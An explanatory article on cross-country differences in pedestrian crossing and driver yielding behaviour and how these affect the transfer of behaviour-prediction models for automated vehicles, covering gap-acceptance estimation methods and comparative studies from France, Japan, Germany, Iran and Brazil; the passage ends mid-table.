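# How pedestrian and driver behaviour differs between cities and countries, and whether prediction models transfer

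## What a model of road behaviour learns, and why place matters

Automated vehicles and many driver-assistance systems use a model called a behaviour forecaster to predict what other road users will do in the next few seconds. Engineers train forecasters on recordings of real traffic from particular streets in particular cities. People cross, yield and merge differently from place to place, so a forecaster that works well in one city may predict badly in another. Roads, signs, vehicles and cameras also differ between cities, and any of these differences can make a forecaster less accurate even if people behave the same way.

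A pedestrian stands at the kerb of a zebra crossing without traffic lights while a car approaches at 30 km/h, 33 metres and about four seconds away. In a town where drivers nearly always stop at such crossings and pedestrians count on it, the best prediction is that she will walk, but in a town where drivers rarely stop, it is that she will wait until the car has passed. A camera on the car could record the same image in both towns, even though they differ in their yielding rate (the share of drivers who slow or stop for a waiting pedestrian) and in what she believes about it.

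Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Agreeing to Cross*, selected 346 short clips from about 240 hours of driving video, most of them from Kremenchuk in Ukraine and from Toronto. Where no signal controlled the traffic, most pedestrians who crossed did so after the driver slowed down or stopped. A few crossed in front of a car that was speeding up, but only when the car was very far away (25.7 seconds on average) or stuck in congestion. Pedestrians may also judge what an approaching car will do from the general pattern of the traffic they have been watching, according to *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018).

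### Yielding as a convention

In one town, drivers stop for people crossing, while in another, pedestrians wait for cars to pass. Either habit works, but trouble starts when drivers and pedestrians follow different ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), the philosopher David Lewis analysed a convention in 1969 as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is arbitrary because another solution would also have worked, and it lasts because nobody has a reason to depart from it while everyone else conforms.

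Some invented payoffs make the mechanism visible. A higher number is a better outcome for that person.

| | Pedestrian walks | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver yields | driver 1, pedestrian 2 | driver 0, pedestrian 0 |
| Driver keeps going | driver −10, pedestrian −10 | driver 2, pedestrian 1 |

Two cells are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither person gains by changing course alone. In one, the driver yields and the pedestrian walks; in the other, the driver goes and the pedestrian waits. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If the pedestrian thinks the driver will yield with probability q, walking is worth 2q − 10(1 − q) to her and waiting is worth 1 − q, so walking is better only when q is above 11/13, or about 85%. For the driver, yielding is better once the chance that the pedestrian will walk exceeds 2/13, or about 15%. A pedestrian who has learned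 that 95% of drivers stop will therefore walk, and one who has learned that 40% stop will wait, even if the two value their time and safety identically. So people in two cities can behave differently without one group being bolder.

There is some dispute about whether this counts as a convention in Lewis's sense. He required that people who conform also prefer that others conform. That holds in the table, because a driver who has stopped would rather the pedestrian walked than stood there. It fails in the game of Chicken, which other researchers use to model the encounter, because the party who gives way would rather the other gave way too. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a survey, describes one such model by Fox and colleagues for unsignalled intersections, in which the vehicle and the pedestrian can each slow or continue. The economist Robert Sugden has argued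 that stable habits in games of this kind are conventions as well. The dispute matters little for forecasting, because more than one habit can persist on either account.

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) simulates what happens when a driver meets the wrong convention. Ten simulated drivers moved around a grid, gaining 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another driver. Across 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. Drivers scored well with the partners they had trained with, but worse when moved into a group with the other habit. Training that included 20 observed actions from the new group, two per driver, led drivers to adopt that group's side of the road, although 20 actions were far too few to teach driving by imitation alone. Nearly everyone in a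 country keeps to the same side of the road, but yielding is less consistent, and on most streets some drivers stop for pedestrians while others do not.

The written law is a weak guide to which habit prevails. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, reports that traffic rules do not always specify what a driver should do, and that social norms usually govern the interactions the rules leave open. Even a clear rule may change little. The United Kingdom introduced Rule H2, on pedestrian priority at junctions, and promoted it with government campaigns, but evidence reviewed in *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (2026) suggests that drivers either do not know the rule or choose not to follow it.

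### What forecasters take in and put out

A crossing predictor outputs the probability that a pedestrian will start to cross within a second or two. The predictors reviewed in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) mainly use video of the pedestrian and her surroundings, often with the position of her limbs. Some also use the distance between her and the vehicle.

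A trajectory forecaster predicts one or more future paths for a road user. For pedestrians, it usually takes 3.2 seconds of past positions and predicts the next 4.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues predicted crossing paths without past positions, using variables such as how long the person had waited, the largest gap in traffic she had let pass, and the distance and speed of the nearest cars.

None of these inputs gives the local yielding rate explicitly. A network trained in a city where drivers stop learns it indirectly, from thousands of examples in which people stepped out and the car slowed. It then applies the same association in the next city.

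The planner, which chooses the vehicle's own path, uses these outputs to compare possible manoeuvres, weighing the chance of a conflict against the drawbacks of slowing down. A car at 30 km/h that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 17 metres to stop. From 33 metres away, the planner has a little under two seconds to begin a gentle stop, which is roughly how far ahead a crossing predictor forecasts. If the forecast probability is too low, the car may have to brake hard or may not stop in time. If it is too high, the car stops for people who had no intention of crossing and holds up the traffic behind it.

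The vehicle's choices also affect the behaviour that the forecaster is trying to predict. UC Santa Cruz reported that Adam Millard-Ball, who models crosswalk encounters as a game of chicken, expects pedestrians to act "with impunity" around automated vehicles because these vehicles are designed to avoid risk. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) describes how some newer systems combine forecasting and planning in a single network. The driving policy itself then learns local habits, and an engineer may have no separate forecast to inspect.

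### Displacement error, open loop and closed loop

Researchers usually score a trajectory forecaster by displacement error, the distance between the predicted and the actual position. If the forecast covers T time steps, with predicted position p̂ₜ and actual position pₜ at step t, then

ADE = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖ and FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖.

Average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions over the whole path, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at its end. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a pedestrian at the kerb will walk at 1.4 m/s for 4.8 seconds, but she doesn't move. If the error is measured every 0.4 seconds, FDE is 6.7 metres and ADE is 3.6 metres. When a forecaster outputs several paths, many benchmarks count only the one closest to the actual path, so a model can score well by including the right path among several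 wrong ones.

Displacement error does not measure the direction of a mistake. A forecast that is one metre off along the pavement makes no difference to the car's planner, while one that is a metre off towards the car's lane may determine whether the car brakes. A model can therefore have a small average error in a new city and still make serious mistakes at the kerb.

Scoring predictions against recorded data is called open-loop testing. Recorded road users cannot react to the model, so if a planner would have stopped where the human driver carried on, the recorded pedestrian still waits, and researchers cannot tell whether she would have crossed. In closed-loop testing, the model drives in a simulation where its actions change what happens next, and researchers score the result.

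*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses two closed-loop scores: success rate, the share of scenes in which the vehicle reaches its goal in time, and realism, how closely the simulated driving resembles recorded human driving. A policy that had learned to drive from recordings in Boston reached its goal in 42% of simulated scenes in Singapore. Possible causes of this poor result include the change from driving on the right to driving on the left and the different road layouts. Closed-loop tests can also miss differences in habits between cities if the simulated road users behave like people in the source city, where the model was trained.

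### Three kinds of shift

A source city and a target city, the new place where someone wants to use the model, can differ in how often each situation arises, P(situation), in how people respond to it, P(action given situation), and in the overall share of an action such as crossing, P(action). P(action) is the sum, over all situations, of P(situation) × P(action given situation).

Three invented towns show how the forms differ. Each gap between cars lasts either 3 or 7 seconds, and a pedestrian either crosses during it or lets it pass. Traffic researchers call this decision gap acceptance.

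| | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaps that last 3 s | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of gaps that last 7 s | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Pedestrians who take a 3 s gap | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Pedestrians who take a 7 s gap | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| Share of all gaps that pedestrians take | 45% | 24% | 24% |

Moving from A to B is covariate shift, meaning that P(situation) changes but P(action given situation) does not. Traffic is denser in B, but people respond to any given gap just as they do in A. A model that has learned A's percentages for each gap length therefore remains correct in B, though in practice it may do worse there because it has seen fewer examples of the situations common in B.

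Moving from A to C is a conditional shift, in which the gaps stay the same but P(action given situation) changes. The forecaster from A gives an 80% chance of crossing where the true figure is 45%, and more recordings from A would not correct it. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to isolating a real case of this. Sixty people in Saarbrücken and sixty in Tokyo crossed a simulated two-lane road in virtual reality, where cars drove at 30 km/h with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds. The participants in Japan chose larger gaps. The road and traffic were the same for both groups, so they cannot explain the difference, although a headset study with sixty people per country is limited evidence of how people cross real streets.

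Base-rate shift is a change in P(action) between datasets. It occurs from A to B and from A to C, and the overall figure is 24% in both, so a lower crossing rate in a new city does not prove that its pedestrians are more cautious. To separate the two cases, researchers need crossing decisions at known gap lengths, from which they can estimate the critical gap (the length that a person is as likely to accept as to reject). Base rates also depend on how the data were selected. Rasouli and colleagues charted 345 sequences in which the pedestrian crossed and 92 in which the pedestrian did not, so 79% of the sequences ended in a crossing. That figure reflects which moments the researchers clipped from 240 hours of video. Recording everyone on the pavement would give a far lower crossing rate, so a predictor trained on the clips could be poorly calibrated on ordinary streets, with probabilities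 that are too high.

Whether a difference between cities counts as covariate or conditional shift depends on the model's inputs. Suppose pedestrians in two cities respond identically to a car that is slowing down, but drivers in one city slow down more often. If the model receives the car's deceleration as an input, the cities differ only in how often each situation occurs, which is covariate shift. If it receives only a still image of the pedestrian, the same difference becomes conditional shift, because pedestrians who look alike act differently in the two cities. Some prediction errors that seem to reflect local culture may therefore result from information the designers left out.

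### What else changes with place

The side of the road people drive on is the plainest example. A model that has learned in Boston to associate danger with near-lane cars arriving from the left will be wrong in Singapore, where they arrive from the right. According to *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, street width and a refuge in the middle of the road also alter which gaps in traffic pedestrians accept. The same review found that pedestrians are more cautious in front of larger vehicles, so people could wait at the kerb more in a city with more buses and lorries, even if their habits were the same as in the source city. Wang and colleagues work from the hypothesis that the map determines much of the difference in how one should drive from city to city.

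A model that perceives a street well can still fail to apply the local meaning of its signs and rules. Ma and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on multiple-choice questions about scenes from six countries. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0% of the perception questions correctly for the United States but 16.4% for Japan. When the researchers added the relevant Japanese rule to the prompt, the score for Japan rose to 82.4%. They think the models often detected the cue, such as Japan's inverted-triangle stop sign, but failed to connect it with the local rule. The gap on ordinary scenes is probably smaller, because the researchers deliberately kept questions whose answers differ between countries. Their answer key also comes from written rules, not from measurements of what drivers do.

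Differences between cameras are the easiest to overlook. Rasouli and colleagues collected their Kremenchuk clips with one model of dashboard camera and their Toronto clips with another, so both the camera and the people change when a predictor trained on one city is tested on the other. Hamburg and Lviv share a camera model, but the dataset has only six clips from Hamburg and four from Lviv.

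## How to measure crossing and driving habits in a city

Researchers need records of the gaps that pedestrians let pass, as well as those they took, to tell a conditional shift from a covariate shift. These records come from roadside cameras, drones, dashboard cameras, virtual-reality (VR) experiments and, less directly, questionnaires.

### Filming real streets

For *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021), Mansour Khaki and Mohammadnazar filmed a Tehran crossing without traffic lights for 90 minutes on a weekday afternoon, using a camera in a commercial building overlooking it. The footage showed 277 pedestrians, who accepted 760 gaps in traffic and rejected 599. They also used it to record walking speeds, waiting times, car speeds and whether each driver gave way.

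Roadside video like this costs little to record, and most of the expense is the labour of timing each gap afterwards. The footage doesn't record who the people are or what they intend to do. The Tehran researchers judged ages by eye, sorting people into young, middle-aged and old. At a crossing with signals, someone standing at a red light may be looking for a gap or waiting for green, and an observer often cannot tell which, as Bandeira, Expósito Martín and Castro Neto (2021) note in *A method for estimating pedestrian critical gap using microsimulation*.

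Researchers can calculate the yielding rate from the same footage, but the result depends on what they count as yielding and which drivers they include. In Tehran the rate was 20%, counting drivers who changed lane to help the pedestrian as well as those who slowed down. If three drivers pass a waiting pedestrian and the fourth stops, the rate is 25% if researchers count every driver, but zero if they count only the first to arrive. Two cities' rates are comparable only if both studies used the same rules.

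A drone films the whole width of the road from above, so a bus in the near lane does not hide the cars beyond it. Bandeira and colleagues used drone footage from the local traffic authority to measure the gaps between vehicles on a wide avenue in Fortaleza, Brazil. They used street-level enforcement cameras to record pedestrians' apparent age and sex, and they also needed 22 observers on the pavement to count traffic. Batteries limit a drone's flight time, and in many cities the operator needs permission to fly over a busy street.

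A dashboard camera films from roughly where an automated vehicle's own cameras will be, and one car can cover many streets in a day. But it records gaps in traffic poorly. If a pedestrian lets the car pass and then crosses behind it, a forward-facing camera shows only that she didn't cross in front. It also misses how long she had been waiting before the car came into view. The driver's behaviour affects the recording too, so a patient driver will film more people crossing than an impatient one on the same street. Useful moments are also rare, and Rasouli and colleagues kept only about three clips for every two hours of driving.

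### Virtual streets and questionnaires

In a VR experiment, the participant wears a headset and walks across an empty room while virtual cars drive past. The researchers choose every gap between cars, so they know exactly which ones each person rejected, and they can offer dangerously short gaps without hurting anyone. They can also test the same person many times. In Zhang and colleagues' Saarbrücken and Tokyo experiment, 120 people completed 60 trials each, yielding 6,945 usable trials.

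The drawback of VR is that participants know the cars cannot hit them. *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) describes a comparison between a real environment and its virtual replica. Most measures hardly differed, but people judged the vehicles to be faster in VR. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) compares a real crosswalk and automated vehicle with a simulated copy. Pedestrians on the real street relied mainly on how the vehicle moved, while those in VR paid more attention to the display that signalled its intentions. In *Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2024), 5 of the 18 participants lost their balance when they first stepped into the virtual road, because they expected a drop at the kerb and the floor was flat.

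These distortions can be large. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Angulo and colleagues that put the critical gap at 5.12 seconds on the street and 7 seconds in VR. When researchers compare two countries in the same simulator, an error like this cancels out if it is equal in both groups, but not if, for example, one group is more used to headsets. *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing* describes one safeguard, pairing the VR experiment with a field test on a real but quiet road.

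Virtual reality headsets are now fairly cheap and portable, unlike rooms with large projection screens, which are expensive and need a lot of space. Participants have to come in one at a time, so samples are usually small, often a few dozen people.

Questionnaires reach many more people for less money. Ye and colleagues describe a 20-item questionnaire in which pedestrians report how often they break rules, make errors, have lapses of attention, act aggressively or behave considerately. Researchers have validated it in seven countries, from the United States to Kenya. An earlier, longer questionnaire worked less well in Chinese, where answers to the items about lapses were too inconsistent with one another. A difference between two countries' scores may therefore come partly from the translation.

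What people say they do also differs from what they do, because someone filling in a form is not judging a moving car. To get closer to a real decision, Ye and colleagues showed 603 people in China a VR-generated video of a convoy of automated trucks and asked them to press a button at the last moment they felt safe to cross. The average accepted gap was 5.35 seconds. However, the gaps grew steadily from 2 to 9 seconds, so waiting always brought a longer gap, which does not happen on a real street.

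### Estimating the critical gap

Cameras can't directly record a person's critical gap, the shortest gap they would accept. TU Delft's *Gap-acceptance theory and models* gives the example of a driver waiting to overtake who rejects gaps of 3, 9, 12 and 7 seconds and then accepts one of 19. An observer can conclude only that the driver's critical gap is between 12 and 19 seconds. The same reasoning applies to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb.

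The average accepted gap is not a reliable substitute for the critical gap because it depends on the traffic as well as on the people. In another of TU Delft's examples, drivers' critical gaps are spread evenly from 7 to 13 seconds, with a median of 10. If the gaps in traffic are spread evenly from 5 to 15 seconds, the median gap drivers accept is about 12.

**Raff's method**, first published in 1950, uses the rejected gaps as well. It defines the critical gap as the length t at which

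(number of accepted gaps shorter than t) = (number of rejected gaps longer than t).

The method is easy to apply, but heavy traffic can distort its results. In the invented cities below, each person faces one gap in traffic, and people in both cities respond to a given gap in the same way.

| Gap | Share accepted in both cities | Quiet city: accepted / rejected | Busy city: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
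| 3 s | 10% | 10 / 90 | 40 / 360 |
| 4 s | 25% | 25 / 75 | 50 / 150 |
| 5 s | 50% | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 6 s | 75% | 75 / 25 | 30 / 10 |
| 7 s | 90% | 90 / 10 | 18 / 2 |

In the quiet city, people accepted 35 gaps shorter than 5 seconds and rejected 35 longer than 5 seconds. Raff's method takes the gap length at which these two counts are equal, so it gives 5 seconds. In the busy city, people accepted 90 gaps shorter than 5 seconds and rejected only 12 longer ones, and the counts are equal at about 4 seconds. A researcher could easily mistake the lower estimate for a sign of bolder pedestrians. *Useful estimation procedures for critical gaps* (1999) treats independence from traffic volume as the most important test of a method. After a series of simulations, it recommends maximum likelihood and a method developed by Hewitt.

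**Logistic regression** models the probability that a person accepts a gap of length g:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·g)).

The computer finds the a and b that best fit the recorded decisions. The probability is one half when a + b·g = 0, so the critical gap is −a/b. For the table above, a is −5.49 and b is 1.10, which gives a critical gap of 5 seconds in both cities.

Researchers can add other variables to the exponent and measure how much each one changes the critical gap. Mansour Khaki and Mohammadnazar did this for Tehran, where the coefficient was 2.021 per second for gap length and 1.854 for a yielding driver. Dividing the second by the first shows that a yielding driver lowered the critical gap by about 0.9 seconds. Each lane further from the starting kerb lowered it by about 0.8 seconds. Their model implies that a lone pedestrian of average speed in average traffic, who has waited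 five seconds and crosses lane by lane, has a critical gap of 3.7 seconds in the first lane and 2.1 seconds in the third. They give 2.75 seconds for the whole crossing, which is inconsistent with their statement that 60% of pedestrians accept a 2-second gap.

Logistic regression makes pedestrians look more cautious than they are when the same person contributes several gaps. A cautious pedestrian who rejects eight gaps before crossing counts nine times in the pooled data, while a bold one who takes the first gap counts once. The bias grows as traffic gets heavier.

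**Maximum likelihood** avoids this by using one pair of numbers per person, the largest rejected gap r and the accepted gap s. If F(g) is the share of people whose critical gap is below g, the probability that a person's critical gap lies between the two is F(s) − F(r). Multiplying over everyone observed gives the likelihood

L = [F(s₁) − F(r₁)] × [F(s₂) − F(r₂)] × … × [F(sₙ) − F(rₙ)],

and the method picks the distribution F that makes L largest. Suppose one pedestrian rejected 5 seconds and accepted 7, and another rejected 3 and accepted 5. If F is the curve in the table, centred on 5 seconds, the two terms are 0.90 − 0.50 and 0.50 − 0.10, so L is 0.16. If the same curve is centred on 6 seconds, the terms are 0.50 and 0.21, and L falls to about 0.11. The data therefore favour 5 seconds.

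The calculation assumes that each person is consistent, so someone who rejects a 6-second gap and then accepts a 5-second one produces a negative term. Pedestrians do behave like this. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had let more or longer gaps go by tended to accept shorter ones. *Critical Gap Analysis based on Pedestrian Behavior during Peak-Hour Traffic* (Kadali and Perumal, 2016) objects that Raff's method and maximum likelihood were designed for drivers and do not reflect how pedestrians choose. *Comparative Study of Pedestrian Critical Gap Estimation Methods at Unsignalized Midblock Crosswalks* (Vinayaraj, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019) compared five methods at five sites in western India and preferred logistic regression because it can take account of both the pedestrian and the vehicles.

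None of the three methods separates caution from perception. Sharma, Chakroborty and Chakraborty (2025), in *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences*, argue that people compare the gap they perceive, rather than the measured gap, with a mental threshold. People tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones, so two groups with the same threshold could accept different measured gaps. This matters little for predicting what people do, but it should make researchers slower to describe one group as more careful.

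Measuring how much one person's behaviour varies from day to day is also hard. Daganzo (1981), in *Estimation of gap acceptance parameters within and across the population*, showed that roadside observations could in theory separate variation within a person from variation between people, but Sharma and colleagues report that Daganzo could not obtain meaningful estimates in practice.

The choice of method can affect a measurement more than a real difference between cities does. Bandeira and colleagues cite a study that applied five methods to pedestrians at one crossing. Four gave a critical gap of around 4 seconds, while the formula in the US *Highway Capacity Manual* gave 8.6 seconds.

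### Walking time and safety margin

The manual's formula involves no observed gaps at all. It belongs to a family of formulas that add the time needed to cross to a margin:

gap = L/S + F,

where L is the width of the road in metres, S is walking speed in metres per second and F is a safety margin in seconds. Zhang and colleagues credit this version to Wan and Rouphail. The *Highway Capacity Manual* uses a default speed of 1.1 m/s and 3 seconds in place of F, to cover the time people take to set off and to clear the road. For a 7-metre road that makes 9.4 seconds.

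On the same 7-metre road, a pedestrian walking at 1.43 m/s, the median speed Zhang and colleagues measured in Germany, takes 4.9 seconds to cross. With a margin of 1.5 seconds, that pedestrian needs a gap of about 6.4 seconds. At 1.48 m/s, the median in Japan, crossing takes 4.7 seconds and the gap falls to about 6.2 seconds.

If the faster group still accepts larger gaps, as the participants in Japan did on average, walking speed cannot explain the difference, so the faster group's F must be larger. For example, if they accept gaps of 6.7 seconds, F = 6.7 − 4.7 = 2.0 seconds. That is 0.5 seconds more than the slower group's margin, although the accepted gaps differ by only 0.3 seconds.

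L in the formula should be the width that people cross in one go. The Tehran crossing was 11 metres wide and took about 8 seconds at the average walking speed, but over 80% of pedestrians there crossed lane by lane, taking a separate gap in each. Using the full width would give a margin far below zero. Walking speed also depends partly on the gap, because people hurry when they have taken a short one. To avoid this problem, Bandeira and colleagues measured speeds in the early morning, when the crossings were quiet, and left out anyone who ran.

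### Confounds in cross-country comparisons

If pedestrians in one city have a critical gap a second longer than those in another, road width alone could explain the difference, since every extra metre adds 0.7 seconds to the crossing at 1.43 m/s. Vehicle speed could also explain it, because people who judge gaps by distance will accept shorter times in front of faster cars. A 5-second gap is 42 metres long when cars drive at 30 km/h and 69 metres at 50 km/h. Petzoldt (2014) considers whether people use distance in place of time, or try to judge time and get it wrong. On real streets, several studies that Ye and colleagues review found that people were less likely to accept a gap when cars were faster, but the Tehran study found no effect.

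Dense traffic offers fewer long gaps and may also make people more willing to accept short ones. In the Tehran model, pedestrians accept a 3-second gap 31% of the time in light traffic and 84% in heavy traffic. Traffic signals bunch cars together and leave long gaps behind each group, even some distance down the road. Bandeira and colleagues had to add a fictitious signal 65 metres upstream in their simulation to reproduce the gaps on one side of the Fortaleza avenue. Signal timing also affects who crosses on red, because people become impatient after waiting about 30 seconds.

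The mix of pedestrians also differs between cities. Older pedestrians tend to take longer gaps, so a city with an older population may look more cautious. *Street crossing behavior in younger and older pedestrians* notes that older pedestrians judge mainly by a vehicle's distance and overestimate their own walking speed. Group size also affects how cautiously people cross, but the direction is unclear. In Tehran, people in groups were more cautious than people alone, while other studies found that larger groups accepted shorter gaps. Zhang and colleagues found that participants in VR shifted towards the gap that the virtual pedestrians beside them took.

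People who volunteer for experiments may not be typical of the city or country being studied. Of the 18 participants in the Sydney study of projected signals, 14 came from abroad and were recent arrivals or had lived in the city for less than five years, so their habits may have been those of their home cities. Of the 603 people in the truck study, 75% were men, 79% were under 35 and 40% had worked in transport, so they were not representative of China's population.

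One remedy is to match sites by choosing crossings in both cities with the same width, speed limit, signals and traffic. Researchers film them at the same times of day and use regression to adjust for remaining differences. They can then compare how people behave in real traffic, with real risk. But if four-lane avenues are common in one city and rare in the other, a matched pair of these avenues will be typical of only one city.

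The other remedy is to put both groups on an identical virtual street. *Cross-Cultural Behavior Analysis of Street-Crossing Pedestrians in Japan and Germany* (Sprenger, Hell and colleagues, 2023) used this approach because direct comparisons are complicated to run on real streets. Zhang and colleagues later analysed the same experiment. A virtual street removes differences in width, speed and density, but it may not be equally familiar to everyone. Germans drive on the right and Japanese on the left, so with a single layout the nearest cars come from the unfamiliar direction for one group. Mirroring the street for that group solves the problem, but the two streets are then no longer identical.

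Neither remedy makes a single site representative. Bandeira and colleagues filmed two signalled crossings on the same avenue in Fortaleza, Brazil, on the same morning, and found that 59% of pedestrians crossed on red at one and 10% at the other. Studies they cite from other countries found 32% in France and 55% in Mumbai, a smaller difference. A researcher who had filmed only one of the Fortaleza crossings could have reported that Brazilians ignore red lights or that they obey them, depending on which crossing it was.

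Filming one crossing for longer doesn't make it more representative of its city. The 95% confidence interval for the first Fortaleza crossing, about 56% to 64%, is narrow but applies only to that crossing. Suppose two cities have the same average share of people who cross on red, but the share varies between crossings within each city with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If researchers film one crossing in each city, the difference between the two crossings will have a standard deviation of about 21 points, however many pedestrians they record. If they film ten in each, the difference between the two cities' averages will have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Researchers will usually learn more about a city from an hour at each of ten crossings than from ten hours at one.

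## How pedestrians cross in different countries

Sueur, Class and colleagues (2013), in *Different risk thresholds in pedestrian road crossing behaviour*, observed pedestrians in the centres of Strasbourg, France, and Inuyama, Japan. In each city they watched one crosswalk with a traffic light and one stretch of road without a crosswalk or light. The sites in the two cities were nearly identical in width, traffic volume and speed limit, according to Miller (2013), in *Culture Influences Pedestrian Behavior at Crosswalks, Study Says*. At the lights, 67% of pedestrians in Strasbourg crossed on red, compared with 7% in Inuyama. On the open road, people in Strasbourg crossed when the gap between cars was at least 9 seconds, compared with 16 seconds in Inuyama.

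The 16-second figure is hard to take literally, because a person walking at 1.43 m/s covers 23 metres in that time, far more than the width of an ordinary street. A review by Hell, Sprenger and colleagues, *Pedestrian Behavior in Japan and Germany*, cites several German studies in which pedestrians needed only 5 to 6 seconds on roads with a 50 km/h limit. The thresholds in Strasbourg and Inuyama may partly reflect the gaps that happened to occur in the traffic. Traffic volumes were similar in the two cities, so the difference between the thresholds is easier to trust than either number.

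### Red lights in Strasbourg and Nagoya

Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017) filmed three signalled crossings in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya between 2011 and 2015 for a larger study, *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*. They recorded each site for an hour a day over six working days. Every site had a 50 km/h limit and enough foot traffic for at least ten people to cross together. From two ten-minute samples of each day's video, they coded 5,445 crossings, 3,814 in Strasbourg and 1,631 in Nagoya. Pedestrians crossed on red in 41.9% of the Strasbourg crossings and 2.1% of the Nagoya ones.

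Those percentages, 41.9% in Strasbourg and 2.1% in Nagoya, include people who reached the kerb while the light was green and so had no red light to disobey. Among people who arrived on red, 76.3% crossed before the light changed in Strasbourg and 5.7% did so in Nagoya. Dividing the first pair of percentages by the second gives the share of pedestrians who arrived on red, about 55% in Strasbourg and 37% in Nagoya. Part of the difference between 41.9% and 2.1% is therefore a covariate shift, because people in Strasbourg met a red light more often. Most of the difference remains among people who arrived on red, and that remainder is a conditional shift for any crossing predictor that takes the colour of the signal as an input.

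In Pelé and colleagues' regression, each extra lane reduced the odds of crossing on red by about 42%, and being in Japan reduced them roughly as much as seven or eight extra lanes would. Men crossed on red more often than women (40.6% against 25.7% in the pooled data), and people in their twenties more often than other age groups. The pooled figures mostly reflect behaviour in Strasbourg, because the Nagoya sample contains only about 35 crossings on red, too few to show differences by age or sex. The regression also treats each crossing as independent, although all of them come from seven sites.

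The timing of red-light crossings also differed. People in Strasbourg crossed throughout the red phase, which lasted about 80 seconds, while those in Nagoya crossed on red only in about the last four seconds (Pelé, Deneubourg and Sueur, 2018, *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossings*). Most of these Nagoya pedestrians were starting early, when the light for cars was already changing. A prediction model given only the colour of the pedestrian signal cannot distinguish these seconds from the middle of the phase, when a pedestrian in Strasbourg may well walk out in front of moving cars.

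Some pedestrians who start to cross on red turn back. In *The light is red*, Jay, Régnier and colleagues (2019) used video from three sites in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya to count pedestrians who hesitated, meaning they slowed or stopped partway and then turned back or sped up. Hesitations occurred in 10.3% of 369 illegal crossings in Nagoya and 5.5% of 1,464 in Strasbourg, although the researchers had expected more in France. Of the 118 people who hesitated, 90 returned to the kerb, so a trajectory forecaster that extends each person's path towards the far pavement would be wrong about all 90.

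### Copying the people ahead

Pedestrians in Strasbourg were twice as likely as those in Nagoya to follow someone who had already stepped out at a red light. When the light was green, pedestrians in Nagoya copied each other more. Once the first person had left the kerb, the others set off in quick succession, whereas departures in Strasbourg were more evenly spaced. Pelé and colleagues found that the first pedestrian to cross on green left the kerb sooner in Strasbourg than in Nagoya, but later work by Pelé, Deneubourg and Sueur found the opposite.

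That later work used a simulation to examine how the copying happens. Suppose k people are already crossing and n are still waiting. The researchers compared three rules for the rate at which each waiting person sets off:

- λ, a fixed rate that ignores other people;
- λ + C·k, which rises with every person already crossing;
- λ + C·k/n, which also rises with the number crossing but falls as the number waiting grows.

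They estimated λ from how long the first person waited before crossing. They estimated C, the strength of copying, from how the intervals between departures changed as more people left. They then ran 1,000 simulated crossings for each setting and compared the results with the video.

| Share crossing on red | French men | French women | Japanese men | Japanese women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 46% | 38% | 2% | 2% |
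| Rule λ | 24% | 19% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| Rule λ + C·k | 50% | 50% | 12% | 4% |
| Rule λ + C·k/n | not tested | not tested | 2% | 2% |

Simulated pedestrians who did not copy others broke the rule far less often than real ones. When they responded only to the number of people already crossing, the simulated rate was close to the observed rate for French men but 12 percentage points too high for French women. For Japan, the simulation matched the video only when the people still waiting made others less likely to cross.

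In the fitted model, if one person is already crossing on red, a waiting Frenchman has about a 6% chance of setting off in the next second, however many others are waiting. For a Japanese man, the chance is about 16% if three people are still waiting, 6% if nine are and 3% if nineteen are. Japanese men in the model therefore follow more readily than Frenchmen when the group is small, but the simulation lets them do so only in the last four seconds of the red phase.

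Pelé, Deneubourg and Sueur conclude that French pedestrians consider only the people who have already stepped off the kerb. Their simulations do not fully support this, because the researchers stopped once the simpler rule fitted the French data and never tested the other rule on it. The Japanese result rests on a small sample. The published version, *Decision-Making Processes Underlying Pedestrian Behaviors at Signalized Crossings* (2019), lists only 57 Japanese pedestrians who followed others across on red (35 men and 22 women), compared with 674 French ones.

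The evidence that pedestrians copy others who cross is stronger than the evidence about the exact form this copying takes. Copying matters for a crossing predictor that handles one pedestrian at a time, because two people with the same posture at the same kerb can have very different chances of crossing, depending on who has just stepped out beside them.

### The same virtual street in Saarbrücken and Tokyo

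Sprenger and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment removed traffic lights and real danger from the comparison. Each of the 120 participants crossed alone with no crossing facility in 15 trials, had a zebra crossing in another 15, and crossed alongside virtual pedestrians in the other 30. Cars kept to a constant 30 km/h and stopped only at the zebra crossing, when the participant was close to it. Every gap length from 2.5 to 8.5 seconds was equally likely. Zhang and colleagues report these waiting times and accepted gaps:

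| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
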